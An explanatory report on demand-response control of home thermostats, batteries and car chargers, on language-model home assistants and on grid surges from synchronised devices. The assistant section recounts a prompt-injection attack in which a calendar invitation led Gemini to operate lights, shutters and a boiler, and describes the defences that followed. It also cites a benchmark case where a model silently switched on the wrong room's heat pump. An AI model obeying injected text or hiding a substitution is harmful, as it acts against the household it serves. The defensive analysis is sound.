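Car chargers suit this kind of control because cars often stay plugged in for much longer than charging takes. Suppose a driver gets home at 6 p.m., needs 21 kWh by 7 a.m. and has a 7 kW charger. Charging takes 3 of the 13 hours, which leaves an aggregator 10 hours of slack. The driver won't notice the delay unless they need the car early, say at midnight. Managed charging was among the main kinds of program that US states and utilities set up in 2025, according to pv magazine USA's *States and utilities took 106 actions to advance VPPs in 2025* (2026).

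Puerto Rico has gone further. Its energy regulator approved automatic enrolment for batteries, which presumes the owner's consent, and the program grew by 460 MW in 2025, according to pv magazine USA's *Ohm Analytics 2025 VPP market report reveals 21% growth in overall capacity* (2026). Automatic enrolment adds capacity quickly partly because many people never look for a program. Utility Dive reports that 54% of American customers outside these programs had not heard of them or did not think their utility offered one. Enrolling such people by default gives the company very little evidence that they know what it may do with their batteries.

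The largest fleets are now the size of power stations. IESO (2026) counts more than 320,000 participants in its Peak Perks thermostat program and expects at least 220 MW from them on peak days, or about 0.7 kW per participant. Sunrun (2026), which installs home solar panels and batteries, has more than 110,000 batteries in over 80,000 Californian homes and says they can supply up to 425 MW together, or nearly 4 kW per battery. A battery contributes more because it can export electricity, whereas an air conditioner can only stop using it. The 425 MW figure is a maximum from Sunrun's own press release, though the company also reports that its batteries averaged more than 360 MW for two hours on 29 July 2025. Homes made up about a third of the 38 GW enrolled across the United States at the end of 2025, and businesses made up most of the rest.

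### One event, from the control room to the thermostat

On 14 July 2026, IESO scheduled 284 MW of demand reductions across Peak Perks and a similar program for businesses, from 4 to 7 p.m. Eastern Standard Time. This was the sixth event of the summer in the log on IESO's *Demand Response* page. IESO can schedule an event in the day-ahead market or on the same day, and it posts a notice beside its public graph of Ontario's demand.

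A contractor runs the thermostat program for IESO and works with the thermostat manufacturers. *Beyond Automation* (Bourg, Godinez and colleagues) describes how commands were sent to thermostats in a Californian field test with 63 homes. The researchers' software sent a schedule to the manufacturer's cloud service, which turned it into commands for individual thermostats. A thermostat rejected the command if someone had switched it off or set it to heating, and never received the command if it had lost its Wi-Fi connection.

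In Ontario, the thermostat cools the house a little more than usual before an event. When the event starts, it raises the temperature setting by up to 2°C, according to Ontario Clean Air Alliance's *2025-2027 Electric Demand Side Management (eDSM) Program Plan* (2025). The air conditioner then runs less until the house warms up. If someone changes the setting during the event, the air conditioner returns to normal operation.

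Huston, Wallace and colleagues (2025) measured the effect for IESO in a randomised trial, reported in *Peak Perks Program Evaluation Report*. They divided volunteers into two groups, adjusted the thermostats of only one group at each event, and swapped the groups between months. In 2024 the average participant used 0.59 kW (32%) less during events. Pre-cooling added about 0.55 kW in the hour before, and cooling homes back down added 0.17 kW in the hour after. A three-hour event therefore cut consumption by about 1.8 kWh and added about 0.7 kWh outside the event, so roughly 40% of the reduction moved to other hours. This is acceptable when the aim is to get through a few difficult hours, although many homes cooling back down at once can create a new peak.

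### Five parties and one device

| Party | What it wants | Why its aims may differ from the others' |
|---|---|---|
| Occupant | A comfortable room, a charged car, power in an outage | May not have agreed to the program |
| Bill payer | Lower bills and the incentive payment | May accept discomfort that someone else feels |
| Aggregator | To deliver the reduction it sold | Loses capacity when people override |
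| Device maker | Sales, access fees and satisfied customers | Controls the connection and the messages that owners see |
| System operator | A reduction of the expected size at the expected time | Needs the total, whichever homes provide it |

The occupant and the bill payer are often the same person, but tenants, children and guests may live with settings that somebody else agreed to.

The money can also be divided very unevenly. In Texas, utilities or the grid's emergency program pay the aggregator EnergyHub about $12 to $40 per kilowatt of reduction, according to EnergyHub's *Program Terms and Conditions* for 2026. If a Texas home reduced its demand by as much as the average Ontario home, EnergyHub would receive roughly $7 to $24 for it. The household gets entries in a draw for $5,000 each season and perhaps a smaller electricity bill. EnergyHub expects up to eight events a season, but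 the terms set no maximum and allow adjustments at any time for tests and emergencies. The household can cancel any event or adjustment.

Device makers charge aggregators for access, and Bourg and colleagues say that program revenue rarely covers both these fees and the cost of recruiting customers. Makers also choose how to present an event to the occupant. One maker's device displayed a piggy bank while changing the temperature, which told the occupant about the saving but not who had asked for the change. An attacker with the same remote access could do much more harm.

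Estimates of the reduction also depend on how it is measured. The Ontario contractor estimated savings from how long air conditioners ran, assuming each used 3.5 kW. Huston and colleagues used electricity meters and found savings that averaged only 60% of the contractor's estimate. Their figure also reflected the fans that many people turn on to stay cool, and it included homes whose thermostats were off or disconnected. The volunteers ran their air conditioners about 16% less than other participants during the hours when events usually happen, so the true gap may be smaller. Still, a system operator that relied on the contractor's estimate would have planned for much more capacity than existed.

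### What is left in a battery after a sale

Thermostat disputes are mostly about comfort, but a battery owner may have bought it to keep the lights on. The backup time is

$$T = \frac{rE}{P}$$

where $E$ is the battery's capacity, $r$ the fraction still stored and $P$ the house's average consumption. A full 13.5 kWh battery runs a house drawing 0.9 kW for 15 hours. If the aggregator has sold it down to a 20% reserve, 2.7 kWh remains, which lasts 3 hours.

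On most days, a household loses nothing by selling power from its battery, because the battery recharges before any outage. Suppose a sale earns $10 and uses 12 hours of backup, and the chance of a long outage before the battery recharges is 1 in 1,000. The expected loss is 0.012 hours of backup, so the sale makes sense unless the household values an hour of backup at more than about $830. But aggregators sell most when the grid is short of power, and outages may be more likely then. If the chance rises to 1 in 20, the threshold falls to about $17 an hour. A family with a freezer full of food or an electric medical device would easily value backup at more than that.

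A program doesn't have to drain batteries that far. Supplying Sunrun's 425 MW for two hours would take about 7.7 kWh from each battery. If they were all 13.5 kWh models and started full, each would have enough left to run this house for more than six hours. Vistra promises in its announcement that participants keep backup power and control during outages, but it gives no minimum reserve. The reserve matters more than the promise, because a household can have complete control of a battery that someone else emptied an hour earlier.

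Like any optimiser, the program that manages the sales keeps a reserve only if its limits require one. In a harsher example of the same problem from RAND, software might divert energy from older, inefficient homes to improve the performance of the whole grid.

### Texas, June 2021

In mid-June 2021, the Texas system operator, ERCOT, asked people to save electricity during hot weather. A Galveston woman found her house uncomfortably warm and saw in the thermostat's activity log that a utility had started an "energy saving" event. KPRC 2's *Local residents say smart thermostats were controlled remotely* (2021) reported that the family's thermostat was enrolled in Smart Savers Texas, which EnergyHub ran.

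CenterPoint Energy, the local utility, told the television station that it had run a test from 2 to 5 p.m. on 16 June, as it did twice a year. CenterPoint notified EnergyHub and other aggregators, and EnergyHub then changed the settings. The program's rules allowed changes of up to 4°F (about 2°C).

EnergyHub's customers had accepted the terms of an energy conservation program in the app for their thermostat or home security system, in exchange for entry in a sweepstakes. Mulder (2021), in *Tucker Carlson distorts Texas' smart thermostat energy conservation programs*, therefore rated false a television host's claim that power companies had acted without permission. Mulder also reported that some customers did not fully understand the terms. One Houston family, whose thermostat came with a home security package, did not know the thermostat was in the program.

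Participants could override the change on the thermostat or in the app, but this was little help to anyone who did not know an event was happening. AppleInsider's *Texas homes heat up as power companies alter smart thermostats* reports that the Houston family received its alert only after the house had warmed up.

The number of homes affected is uncertain because neither company gave a figure in its statement to KPRC 2. The state regulator later counted 74,694 households enrolled in the thermostat programs of CenterPoint and two other utilities in 2021, according to KPRC 2's *You may be giving others access to change your home thermostat* (2022). That count includes enrolled households whether or not their homes warmed up on 16 June, and it leaves out programs run by electricity retailers.

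### Colorado, August 2022

On a Tuesday in August 2022, with temperatures above 90°F (32°C), Xcel Energy locked 22,000 Colorado customers out of their thermostats for several hours, with no way to override the settings. The count comes from Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'* and matches Boston 25 News's figure for the program's total membership. One customer found his thermostat locked at 78 or 79°F (about 26°C), and some people reported indoor temperatures as high as 88°F (31°C).

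Emmett Romine, an Xcel vice president, attributed the lockout to an unexpected outage in Pueblo combined with hot weather and heavy use of air conditioning. It was the first lockout in the program's six years. He pointed out that customers had joined voluntarily, in return for $100 and then $25 a year, and had agreed to give up some control. Tony Talarico, whose thermostat was locked, said he had no idea that Xcel could do this.

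Xcel Energy's terms in Minnesota, which South Dakota's regulator received in a 2019 case, indicate what such an agreement could contain. Customers could opt out of most events, but not of the "Mandatory Events" that Xcel could call if a reliability coordinator declared that the local grid could no longer meet expected demand. Colorado's terms may have been different. If they were similar, Colorado customers had agreed to the lockout, but under a clause that Xcel had not used there in six years, and they had learned from every earlier event that they could override.

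The sign-up page for Xcel Energy's program, which covers Colorado and Minnesota among other states, now offers customers the right to "opt out of any event, any time".

A lockout is technically easy. In the field test by Bourg and colleagues, the aggregator could block overrides on one of the two thermostat brands through a setting in the command it sent, but the researchers did not use that setting.

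### How often people override

In Ontario, between 14% and 33% of participants opted out of each event in 2024, and the share was higher on hotter days. An earlier study that Bourg and colleagues cite found an opt-out rate of 14.8% in California over the 2019 season, and the total reduction fell by about the same percentage. For emergencies in Texas in the summer of 2025, the thermostat maker ecobee reports average participation of about 73% among 40,000 devices. The other 27% may include devices that were off or disconnected as well as those that people overrode.

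In tests by Bourg and colleagues, by contrast, opt-outs stayed steady as temperatures rose. More thermostats also completed their events, partly because fewer were switched off or in heating mode. Ontario's much larger program is better evidence on this point, but climate or the size of the temperature change could also explain the different results.

How a company runs an event affects how many people tolerate it. In the Californian test, one scheme changed the setting every hour to follow prices more closely. It produced up to seven notifications per event, and no thermostat completed all its commands on any day. Opt-outs were slightly more common with pre-cooling, which programs use partly to keep people comfortable. In interviews, people said they noticed the warmth more after the house had been cold. The sample was too small to support firm conclusions.

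Published override rates probably understate how many people object, because utilities remove customers who override often. When South Dakota's regulator asked why Xcel Energy should pay people who could opt out, the company answered that it tracked opt-outs and could remove anyone who abused them. A program that removes these customers will report fewer overrides each year even if no one is more satisfied with it.

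Automation still works much better than asking people to act. Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Take the Load Off*, randomised the timing of events in three programs and found that fully automated homes cut their consumption five times as much as homes where someone had to act. Smart equipment made no difference if it still required effort. Because people tend not to act, their silence is also a poor sign of consent. In the Ontario survey, about one in five respondents did not know that the program would adjust their thermostat, even though they had enrolled.

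### Firm control or a guaranteed override

A flexible home is most valuable when the grid is close to its limits. Van Soest and colleagues modelled one very cold week in Europe for RAND. Using software to reduce heating and cooling loads cut average costs by around 10% and more than doubled energy reserves. Shifting consumption to cheaper hours had little effect on prices, but it improved reserves and prevented sharp swings in demand. These are results from a model, and the larger benefit came from commercial and industrial buildings, so they don't show that locking home thermostats would help as much.

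The argument for firm control is that a system operator has to know how much demand will fall. According to *Quantifying the Impact of Participant Override Behavior*, a study of summer air-conditioning programs, estimates that ignore overrides could greatly overstate the programs' value to the grid. If demand falls too little, the operator may have to disconnect whole streets, including people who never joined a program and people who depend on medical equipment. A few hours at 79°F is a much smaller imposition, and participants have accepted money for it.

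A lock adds only modest capacity, though. Ontario's homes delivered an average of 0.59 kW each after overrides. If Colorado's 22,000 homes would have delivered the same without a lock, with a quarter of households overriding, the lock would have added about 4 MW. The same calculation gives about 60 MW for Ontario's 320,000 participants, so the case for locking strengthens as fleets grow.

An aggregator can also deliver a reliable total despite overrides by promising less than its fleet could deliver. ecobee says its Texan thermostats delivered a median of 99% of the promised capacity with participation of only 73%. But the aggregator has to plan for the worst day instead of the average. If 33% of people override instead of 14%, it needs about 28% more homes to deliver the same reduction. Those extra homes cost money, and Ontario's program already returned less than half of what it cost to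 run in 2024, though IESO expects that to improve as initial recruitment costs fall.

The strongest reason for an unconditional override is that the occupant knows things the aggregator doesn't. A thermostat can measure that a room is at 82°F, but it can't detect that a newborn is asleep there or that someone's medication makes heat dangerous. The person who accepted the terms may not be home. A temperature limit would help, but no single limit is safe for everyone.

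For heating and cooling, households should therefore keep the override, and the aggregator should promise less to allow for overrides. Programs could pay more to households that knowingly choose a firm version, provided it has a temperature limit and an exception for medical need, and people see the word "locked" before they sign up. Firm control suits home batteries better, because a household can choose in advance how much energy to keep for itself and let the aggregator rely on the rest.

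## What goes wrong when a language model runs home devices?

A voice assistant is supposed to act for the household, unlike an aggregator, which has its own commitments to meet. The main risks are that the assistant misunderstands what someone wants or follows instructions from someone else. A language model accepts loosely worded requests, so many more sentences can activate a device.

### What the assistants can operate

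Google has two versions of Gemini that control homes. The Gemini app is a personal assistant, while Gemini for Home serves everyone in the house, according to Google's product page *gemini for home voice assistant*.

In 2024 the Gemini app's first home-control feature covered lights, thermostats, heaters, fans, washing machines and curtains. Google's list of supported devices left out locks, gates, cameras and video doorbells, as T3 noted at the time. As of April 2026, the restriction had narrowed to some actions on security devices, such as unlocking a door, for which the app sent the user to the Google Home app, according to Google. The company also warns that home controls are "for convenience only" and that nobody should rely on Gemini where someone could get hurt if a device failed to start or stop.

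Gemini for Home runs on speakers and displays, with early access in 20 countries. According to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant*, once a household switches, everyone there can use the new assistant immediately, and the household can't go back to the older Google Assistant. Home control is part of the free service. The guide has no rule about locks and doesn't list any actions that need confirmation, so the phone app's limits may not apply to speakers.

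Users report different experiences with the same kind of device. In *Gemini can't control devices that require a PIN*, a post on Google's user forum, ElPell complained that Gemini on a watch refused to open a garage door. In *"Alexa, Open Overhead Garage Door" w/o PIN*, a thread on another forum, a user could open a garage door through Google without a PIN, but Amazon's Alexa required one. The two users had different equipment, but their reports suggest that an owner has to test each door with each assistant to find out what the assistant will do.

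Amazon set its PIN rule for the original Alexa. According to Consumer Reports, unlocking was off by default, and an owner who wanted it had to re-enter the account password, choose a PIN and say it aloud every time. The security company Alarm.com has a similar rule for its Alexa service. *Alarm.com Skill Enable secure commands* lists unlocking a door, opening a garage and disarming an alarm as commands that the user must first allow and that need a four-digit PIN. A Consumer Reports reviewer found that Alexa+, the newer version built on language models, accepts much looser wording. That makes a PIN more useful, since an owner can no longer assume that only a precise command will open the door.

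The standard interface of Home Assistant, a free program that many enthusiasts run on a computer at home, instead gives a language model a fixed set of requests, which it can use only on devices the owner has made available. The model can't carry out administrative tasks. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which the researchers found this interface too restrictive and connected their agents to a more powerful one, to simulate a user with full privileges. They wrote each of the agent's tools by hand to limit what it could do by mistake, and left critical devices out of the test home.

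### From a sentence to a command

Suppose someone says, "It's freezing in here, warm up the study before my call at three." The language model reads the transcribed request along with a list of rooms and devices, or uses tools to look them up. It has to choose a device $d$, one of that device's functions $s$ and the settings $p$, which together make an action:

$$a = d.s(p), \qquad \mathcal{H}_{t+1} = T(\mathcal{H}_t, a)$$

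Here $\mathcal{H}_t$ is the state of the whole home before the action, and $T$ gives the state afterwards. The notation comes from *SMH-Bench* (2026), a test of home assistants developed by researchers at the appliance maker Midea and several universities. In the example, the action might be to set the study heater to 21°C, starting at 2:30. Software checks that the heater has this function and that 21 is within its range, then sends the command, often through the manufacturer's server.

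That check would catch a request for 900°C but not a valid command sent to the wrong heater. In *SimuHome* (2025), another simulated test, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was asked to warm a kitchen that had no heat pump. It switched on the one in the living room without mentioning that the kitchen had none.

"Freezing in here" is also vague. The speaker may be in the hall, and the person may want a heater on, a window shut or the air conditioning off. The request might be impossible too, if the heater is already at full power and the study can't reach 21°C by three. A good assistant would ask what the person meant and, if the request was impossible, explain why.

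Device information can be out of date by the time a command runs. In *SimuHome*, an assistant asked to turn off the kitchen lights when the dishwasher finishes has to read the remaining time and schedule the lights for that moment. If somebody then pauses the dishwasher for ten minutes, the lights still go out at the original time, before the dishwasher finishes. A thermostat setting can also change after the assistant checks it if an aggregator starts an energy-saving event.

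Finally, the assistant may report a success that never happened. The scheduling tool in *SimuHome* confirms that it has stored a command, but sends the assistant no error if the command later fails. *SimuHome* does this because real platforms can't check a future command in advance either. The assistant can then truthfully say "I've scheduled the heater," and the person will expect a warm study even if the heater never turns on.

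### How often they fail in tests

*HomeBench* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 language models on 100 simulated homes, each with at least 47 devices. Many of the requests involved a device or function that didn't exist, so the correct response was to report an error.

GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, correctly rejected 79% of impossible requests that involved one device. When a request named several devices and every part was impossible, it got none of the 97 test cases completely right. Adding four worked examples to its instructions raised these scores to 87% and 62%. The score of zero partly reflects strict grading, since one wrong part made the whole answer count as a failure. On a measure that gives partial credit, GPT-4o scored 55% without examples. Some of its errors were only in formatting, such as misplaced quotation marks, which a real product could correct automatically.

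Models had more trouble with requests that mixed possible and impossible parts, such as asking for the hall light and the garage heater in a house with no garage heater. Even with worked examples, the best model handled only 38% of these correctly. GPT-4o also rejected valid requests, in one case refusing to set a bedroom light to 50% because the light was off.

Newer models do much better on clear commands. *SimuHome* gave 18 models 600 tasks in simulated homes where temperature, humidity, light and air quality change as devices run. GPT-5.1 had the best results overall:

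| Type of request | Success when possible | Success when impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Question about the home | 100% | 94% |
| Explicit command | 86% | 92% |
| Vague wish | 80% | 50% |
| Action at a set time | 60% | 100% |
| Action when an appliance finishes | 72% | 92% |
| Two appliances timed together | 56% | 44% |

For an impossible request, the model succeeded if it recognised the problem and explained it to the user. Each percentage comes from 50 tasks, so the 50% for impossible vague wishes could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 64% in a larger test, but it is still clearly worse than the 92% for explicit commands. If a user names a missing heat pump, the model can look for that specific device, but if the user says "the kitchen is cold", the model has to look for a remedy and then realise that none exists.

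Scheduling is difficult partly because the model gets little feedback. In more than 40% of the successful explicit commands, the model first made an invalid call, read the error message and tried again. It gets no such message for a scheduled command. When told to review its own schedules, the assistant repaired at most 18.5% of the failures in one group of tasks and none in another. When the simulator immediately reported that a command had failed, it repaired 55% to 67%. A home platform can't provide that signal before the scheduled time, but it could check afterwards whether a heater came on and alert the owner if it didn't.

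*SMH-Bench* tested newer models in larger homes, with up to 135 devices. The best of its 13 models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed 85.2% of 1,100 tasks when it had to look up device information itself. It scored 94% on simple commands and 92% on ambiguous requests, where the correct response was sometimes to ask a question. The 92% is compatible with GPT-5.1's 50%, because many ambiguous requests in *SMH-Bench* had a workable answer.

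Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 64% on automations, such as turning on the hall and staircase lights whenever a sensor detects motion. This is the most worrying result in the test because a faulty automation may not run until the family is asleep or on holiday, whereas someone who asks for a lamp and gets the wrong one notices at once and tries again.

Models also did worse in larger homes. Given a full summary of the home, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 95.3% in small homes and 83.8% in the largest. Letting a model look up devices helped with some tasks and hurt others. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 61% to 91% on ambiguous requests when it could look up devices first, while GPT-5.4 fell from 65% to 49% on automations because each extra step gave it another chance to make a mistake.

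The tests are better evidence of which kinds of request go wrong than of how often a household's smart speaker fails. The researchers chose difficult requests, and commercial assistants have their own instructions and software checks.

Tests also suggest that a home assistant can't be relied on to warn of problems. *SmartBench* (2026) gave 13 models 4,400 records of device activity, half of them abnormal, such as a heater and an air conditioner running at the same time. Almost all the models did poorly, and even when one detected a problem, it often misidentified the cause.

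### When the words come from someone else

An assistant in a living room picks up conversations, phone calls and the television. Gemini for Home has an optional setting that keeps it listening for a few seconds after each answer, so that people don't have to repeat "Hey Google". During those seconds, it could mistake anything it picks up for the next request.

*PromptShield Home* (2026) tests whether assistants can distinguish similar situations that call for different responses. Two researchers acted out 19 scenes in a home with a smart speaker, lights, cameras and a television. Some scenes came in pairs that differed in one important detail, such as a real fall and a yoga pose, or a command and someone talking to themselves. In 7 of the scenes, someone speaks without addressing the assistant, and the correct response is to do nothing. The test can reveal a weakness, but it has too few scenes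 to estimate how often that weakness would matter.

In prompt injection, a language model mistakes outside text, such as an email, web page or calendar entry, for an instruction from its user. Unlike overheard speech, which is usually an accident, prompt injection can be deliberate. It can happen because the model receives the owner's request and the outside text as one sequence of tokens. Training teaches the model to give them different weight, but nothing in the sequence guarantees that it will.

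In *Invitation Is All You Need* (August 2025), Nassi, Cohen and Yair put instructions inside a calendar invitation. After reading the invitation, the Gemini assistant turned off the lights, opened the shutters and switched on the boiler in a Tel Aviv apartment, though the owner had asked for none of this. Gemini already had permission to use these devices, so the attack did not require breaking into them.

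The researchers staged the home attack as a demonstration, and Google said that malicious hackers had not exploited the weaknesses. It was one of 14 attacks the researchers carried out on Gemini assistants. They judged 73% of the threats they analysed to be high or critical risk, but this figure does not measure how often attacks succeeded.

The researchers had told Google about the problem in February 2025. Google added software that looks for instructions hidden in outside content, and required users to confirm more of the sensitive actions. After these changes, the researchers lowered their ratings to between very low and medium.

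Documented harm of this kind in real homes is hard to find. Public complaints, like the one about the garage door, are more often about assistants refusing to act. The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence of safety, since a family whose boiler came on at night would be unlikely to suspect a calendar entry. Attackers with access to someone's account also have easier ways to make money than opening the shutters.

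However, outsiders are gaining more ways to influence home devices. Gemini can now start home automations when it recognises an event on a security camera, such as an animal at the bins or an unattended parcel, according to T3's *Google Gemini can now trigger your smart home routines*. A passer-by who can't edit the family calendar can still walk in front of the camera. This hardly matters if the automation only turns on a porch light, but one that opened the garage on recognising the owner's car would need much stronger evidence than a picture.

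### Which defences are worth the inconvenience

Asking users to confirm actions protects against both misunderstandings and injected instructions, provided people pay attention to the questions. Suppose a household makes 30 requests a day. An assistant that confirmed every one would ask about 11,000 questions a year, and most people would soon say yes without listening. If only two of the 30 involve a door, an alarm or a heating appliance, an assistant that confirmed just those would ask about 730.

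Some people will find even that too many. ElPell used voice control to open the garage while riding a bike, when getting out a phone is awkward. The other garage owner found Alexa's PIN so slow that he planned to use Google, which did not require one, when he was in the car. A safeguard can therefore send users to a competitor without it.

It is more important to confirm new automations than most single commands, because models handle automations badly and automations keep running. The assistant could read back the trigger and the action, for example "every weekday at 2:30, study heater to 21 degrees, until you cancel it." Ordinary software should generate this sentence from the stored command, because if the language model writes it, the same misunderstanding or injected instruction that produced a bad command could also produce a reassuring description of it. Confirming each automation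 would take the household a few seconds.

Limits on the assistant's tools work even when no one is paying attention. A model that has no function for unlocking the door can't unlock it, however persuasive the text it has read. Home Assistant's standard interface works this way, as does the Gemini app's rule on unlocking. But the limits have to be based on how dangerous each device is, and the usual division between security devices and everything else misses some dangers. A heater that comes on beside a pile of laundry, for example, can do more damage than an unlocked door. Google's list included heaters from the start.

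Separating outside text from commands is the most direct defence against prompt injection. In a simple version, once the model has read an email or a calendar entry, it can't use the device tools until the user speaks again. But this would also block a request to warm the study before a meeting, which needs both the calendar and the heater. In a better version, a separate program reads the calendar and passes only the meeting's start time to the model. An attacker can still waste some heat by putting a wrong time in an invitation, but can't use it to send the model an instruction to open the shutters. This version takes more engineering, because developers have to decide for each task which facts the program may pass to the model.

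The last defence is in the equipment. A water heater has its own thermostat, and normally a separate cut-out in case the thermostat fails. Neither should depend on the assistant or the internet. If an attacker switched on a cold 150-litre tank and the thermostat stopped it at 60°C, the household would lose about 8 kWh of electricity, which costs roughly as much as a cup of coffee. The cut-out never operates in normal use, so it doesn't inconvenience the household, and manufacturers have no good reason to let any software override it.

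Hardware limits can't protect a door in the same way, because an unlocked door is a normal condition and the lock can't detect whether the person outside is the owner's daughter or a burglar. For locks, garage doors and alarms, requiring a PIN or a confirmation on the owner's phone is worth the delay.

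## What happens when many home devices follow the same clock or price?

Home devices can strain the grid even when each one works properly and does what its owner wants. A single charger that waits for the cheap rate saves its household money without affecting anyone else, but if every charger in a city waits for the same hour, the grid has to supply a large new load all at once. Air conditioners can cause a similar jump when they all cool homes back down after a demand-response event, and so can battery programs that plan around the same price forecast.

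### How a cheap hour creates a peak

Engineers size local networks assuming that neighbours use power at different times. Suppose ten homes on a street each have the car from the earlier example, which needs 21 kWh overnight from a 7 kW charger. If charging is spread evenly over 13 hours, the ten cars draw 16 kW. If they all start at 9 p.m., they draw 70 kW until midnight. The cars use the same energy either way, but starting together needs more than four times the capacity.

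Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition*, explain this with a sizing rule that Boiteux and Stasi published in 1964. The capacity a transformer needs is

$$q_T = \sum_i (\bar{q}_i + \lambda K_i \sigma_i)$$

where $\bar{q}_i$ is the average peak demand of household $i$, $\sigma_i$ is how much that demand varies, $K_i$ is how closely its highs coincide with those of the whole group, and $\lambda$ is a safety margin. A car charger increases $\sigma_i$ because it draws so much more than other appliances. A cheap period that starts at the same time for everyone can increase $K_i$ too. The last transformer before the customer often serves fewer than a dozen homes, so a few chargers can overload it. It can carry up to twice its rated load for a short time, which means that repeated overloads usually wear it out early instead of causing an immediate power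 cut.

Time-of-use tariffs give many homes the same schedule by charging more in the hours when demand is usually high. In an example from KVIA's *This tech could keep EVs from stressing the grid* (2026), the high rate runs from 4 to 9 p.m., and every EV owner could start charging at 9. In Britain, 2.6 million households have a time-of-use tariff, about 2 million of them on older, simple tariffs with a fixed cheap period at night, according to LCP Delta's *Beyond Tariffs* (2025). Parts of Australia gained a new shared schedule in July 2026, when eligible households became entitled to three free hours of daytime electricity, according to FutureFive's *Smart EV charging could save Australians $600 a year* (2026).

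### A million chargers in one second

A surge that is large enough affects the frequency of the whole grid. The energy stored in the grid's rotating machines is proportional to the square of their speed, so a 1% fall in frequency releases about 2% of it. If demand suddenly exceeds supply by $\Delta P$ while the machines hold energy $E$, frequency initially changes at the rate

$$\frac{df}{dt} = -\frac{f_0\,\Delta P}{2E}$$

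where $f_0$ is the normal frequency. Take a 50 Hz grid with 120 GW-seconds of stored energy, an illustrative figure, and a million 7 kW chargers that start in the same instant. The shortfall is 7 GW, and frequency falls at 50 × 7 / (2 × 120), or about 1.46 Hz per second, before anything responds. It would reach 48.8 Hz, the level at which British relays disconnected customers in August 2019, in about 0.8 seconds, slightly less time than automatic frequency response took to begin that day.

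Britain's system operator, NESO, currently has to cover a sudden loss of up to 1,400 MW, according to its *Operability Strategy Report*. It expects this figure to rise to 1,800 MW as larger power stations connect. Seven gigawatts is five times the current 1,400 MW.

If the same chargers start evenly over ten minutes, the load rises by about 12 MW per second. After ten seconds it has grown by 117 MW, which automatic response can absorb while other generators and batteries increase their output. The grid still needs 7 GW of extra supply by the end of the ten minutes, but operators have time to bring it on.

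A real fleet would start somewhere between these two extremes. *Operational Metering Requirements* (Akoury and Scheper, 2025), a study by the consultancy DNV, assumes that a car takes 30 seconds to reach full charging power. The million chargers would then add 233 MW per second, and without any response, frequency would fall to 48.8 Hz in about seven seconds. Automatic response would have time to start, but Britain holds far too little of it. On the same assumptions, charging stops in about 3 seconds, so if the whole fleet stopped together, frequency would rise almost as abruptly as it would fall after an instant start.

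The formula applies to the shortfall, so devices starting together do less damage if the control room expects it. NESO is concerned that price-driven devices will make such jumps in demand larger and harder to forecast. British prices change every half hour, and companies that control fleets of devices told DNV's interviewers that they were likely to act when the price changes because that earns the most. Akoury and Scheper modelled household devices for 2035 and found that their combined demand could change by as much as 37.3 GW from one hour to the next in the scenario with the most devices, and by 6.6 GW in the scenario with the fewest. Britain's peak demand today is a little under 60 GW. NESO has also warned that half-hour pricing is too coarse to produce the smooth demand a grid needs.

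### How identical optimisers can swing for ever

A price that responds to demand would make a crowded hour expensive and shift some car charging to other hours, but this can fail if the price arrives late.

Suppose 1,000 chargers of 7 kW each must choose between two night-time slots, A and B. The supplier sets each slot's price at 10 cents per kWh, plus 1 cent per kWh for every megawatt of charging in that slot the night before. Every charger runs the same program, which picks the cheaper slot, or A if the prices are equal.

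| Night | Price in A | Price in B | Load in A | Load in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 cents | 10 cents | 7 MW | 0 |
| 2 | 17 cents | 10 cents | 0 | 7 MW |
| 3 | 10 cents | 17 cents | 7 MW | 0 |
| 4 | 17 cents | 10 cents | 0 | 7 MW |

The load keeps swinging between the two slots indefinitely. An even split would put 3.5 MW in each slot at 13.5 cents, but if 501 cars chose A one night and 499 chose B, all 1,000 would choose B the next. Every owner pays 10 cents every night, so the program seems to any one household to be working perfectly. None of the programs predicts the others' choices, which would be a different problem.

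Staggering the cars by assigning half to each slot stops the swing completely. If instead only a tenth of the cars in the more expensive slot can move on any night, the split settles after about a week into a small swing between 53–47 and 47–53.

A capacity limit also works. If each slot accepts at most 3.5 MW, the cars can fit only by splitting evenly between the slots. With a limit of 4 MW, the load alternates between 4 and 3 MW, which the network can tolerate if its equipment is rated for 4 MW. Energy Networks Association's *Is randomised delay from smart chargers a long-term solution?* describes a related method used in Australia, where the capacity available to cars depends on the local network's spare capacity at that moment.

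The supplier could also remove the delay by updating the price after each car books its slot. In Flath and Gottwalt's simulation of 900 German households, a price posted in advance produced a peak about 11 times as high as under a flat tariff. Updating the price after each charging decision brought the peak below the flat-tariff level.

Theory gives some reason to expect instability outside the two-slot example. *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing* (2011) models a market where suppliers pass wholesale prices directly to consumers. Demand and price then affect each other, and this loop is likely to become more volatile, and possibly unstable, as storage makes consumers more responsive. *Multi-scale Transactive Control In Interconnected Bulk Power Systems* (2017) reviews earlier research that found such loops were less stable when all demand responded to the price. Real fleets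 have some protection because cars leave at different times and need different amounts of energy, so they don't all make the same choice.

### Whether real prices spread the load

Researchers disagree about how large these peaks will become. Hirth (2026), in *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks*, reviewed 44 studies of cars that respond to prices. Almost all found a new peak, and many found it was at least double the old one. But 34 of the 38 simulations fixed prices in advance, so a million cars could charge in the cheapest hour without raising the price.

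Hirth then simulated 100 German households, half of which had a car that charged and sold power back according to hourly prices. When those prices did not respond to demand, the highest demand on the households' shared transformer rose by 260%. When national demand set the prices in the model, it rose by 5%. Both figures exclude growth in proportion to the extra electricity the cars use. Including that growth, which the transformer also has to carry, the rise with responsive prices is about a quarter.

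This seriously challenges the earlier simulations, but it depends on three conditions. First, the price has to respond to demand, and a tariff that drops at 9 p.m. every night doesn't. Second, cars have to be spread evenly across the country, because a national price barely moves when one wealthy suburb charges at once. When Hirth's model had the same share of cars locally but only a quarter as many nationally, the peak rose by 78% even with responsive prices. Finally, electricity retailers have to predict their customers' reaction correctly when they buy power, and Hirth acknowledges that anecdotal evidence suggests they don't. If they predict badly, the market could behave more like the two-slot example than the smooth result in the model.

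The simulation also uses hourly steps, with one test in quarter-hour steps, so it can't show the jump in power in the first seconds after a price changes. A fleet could keep its hourly average within every limit and still disturb grid frequency at the start of the hour.

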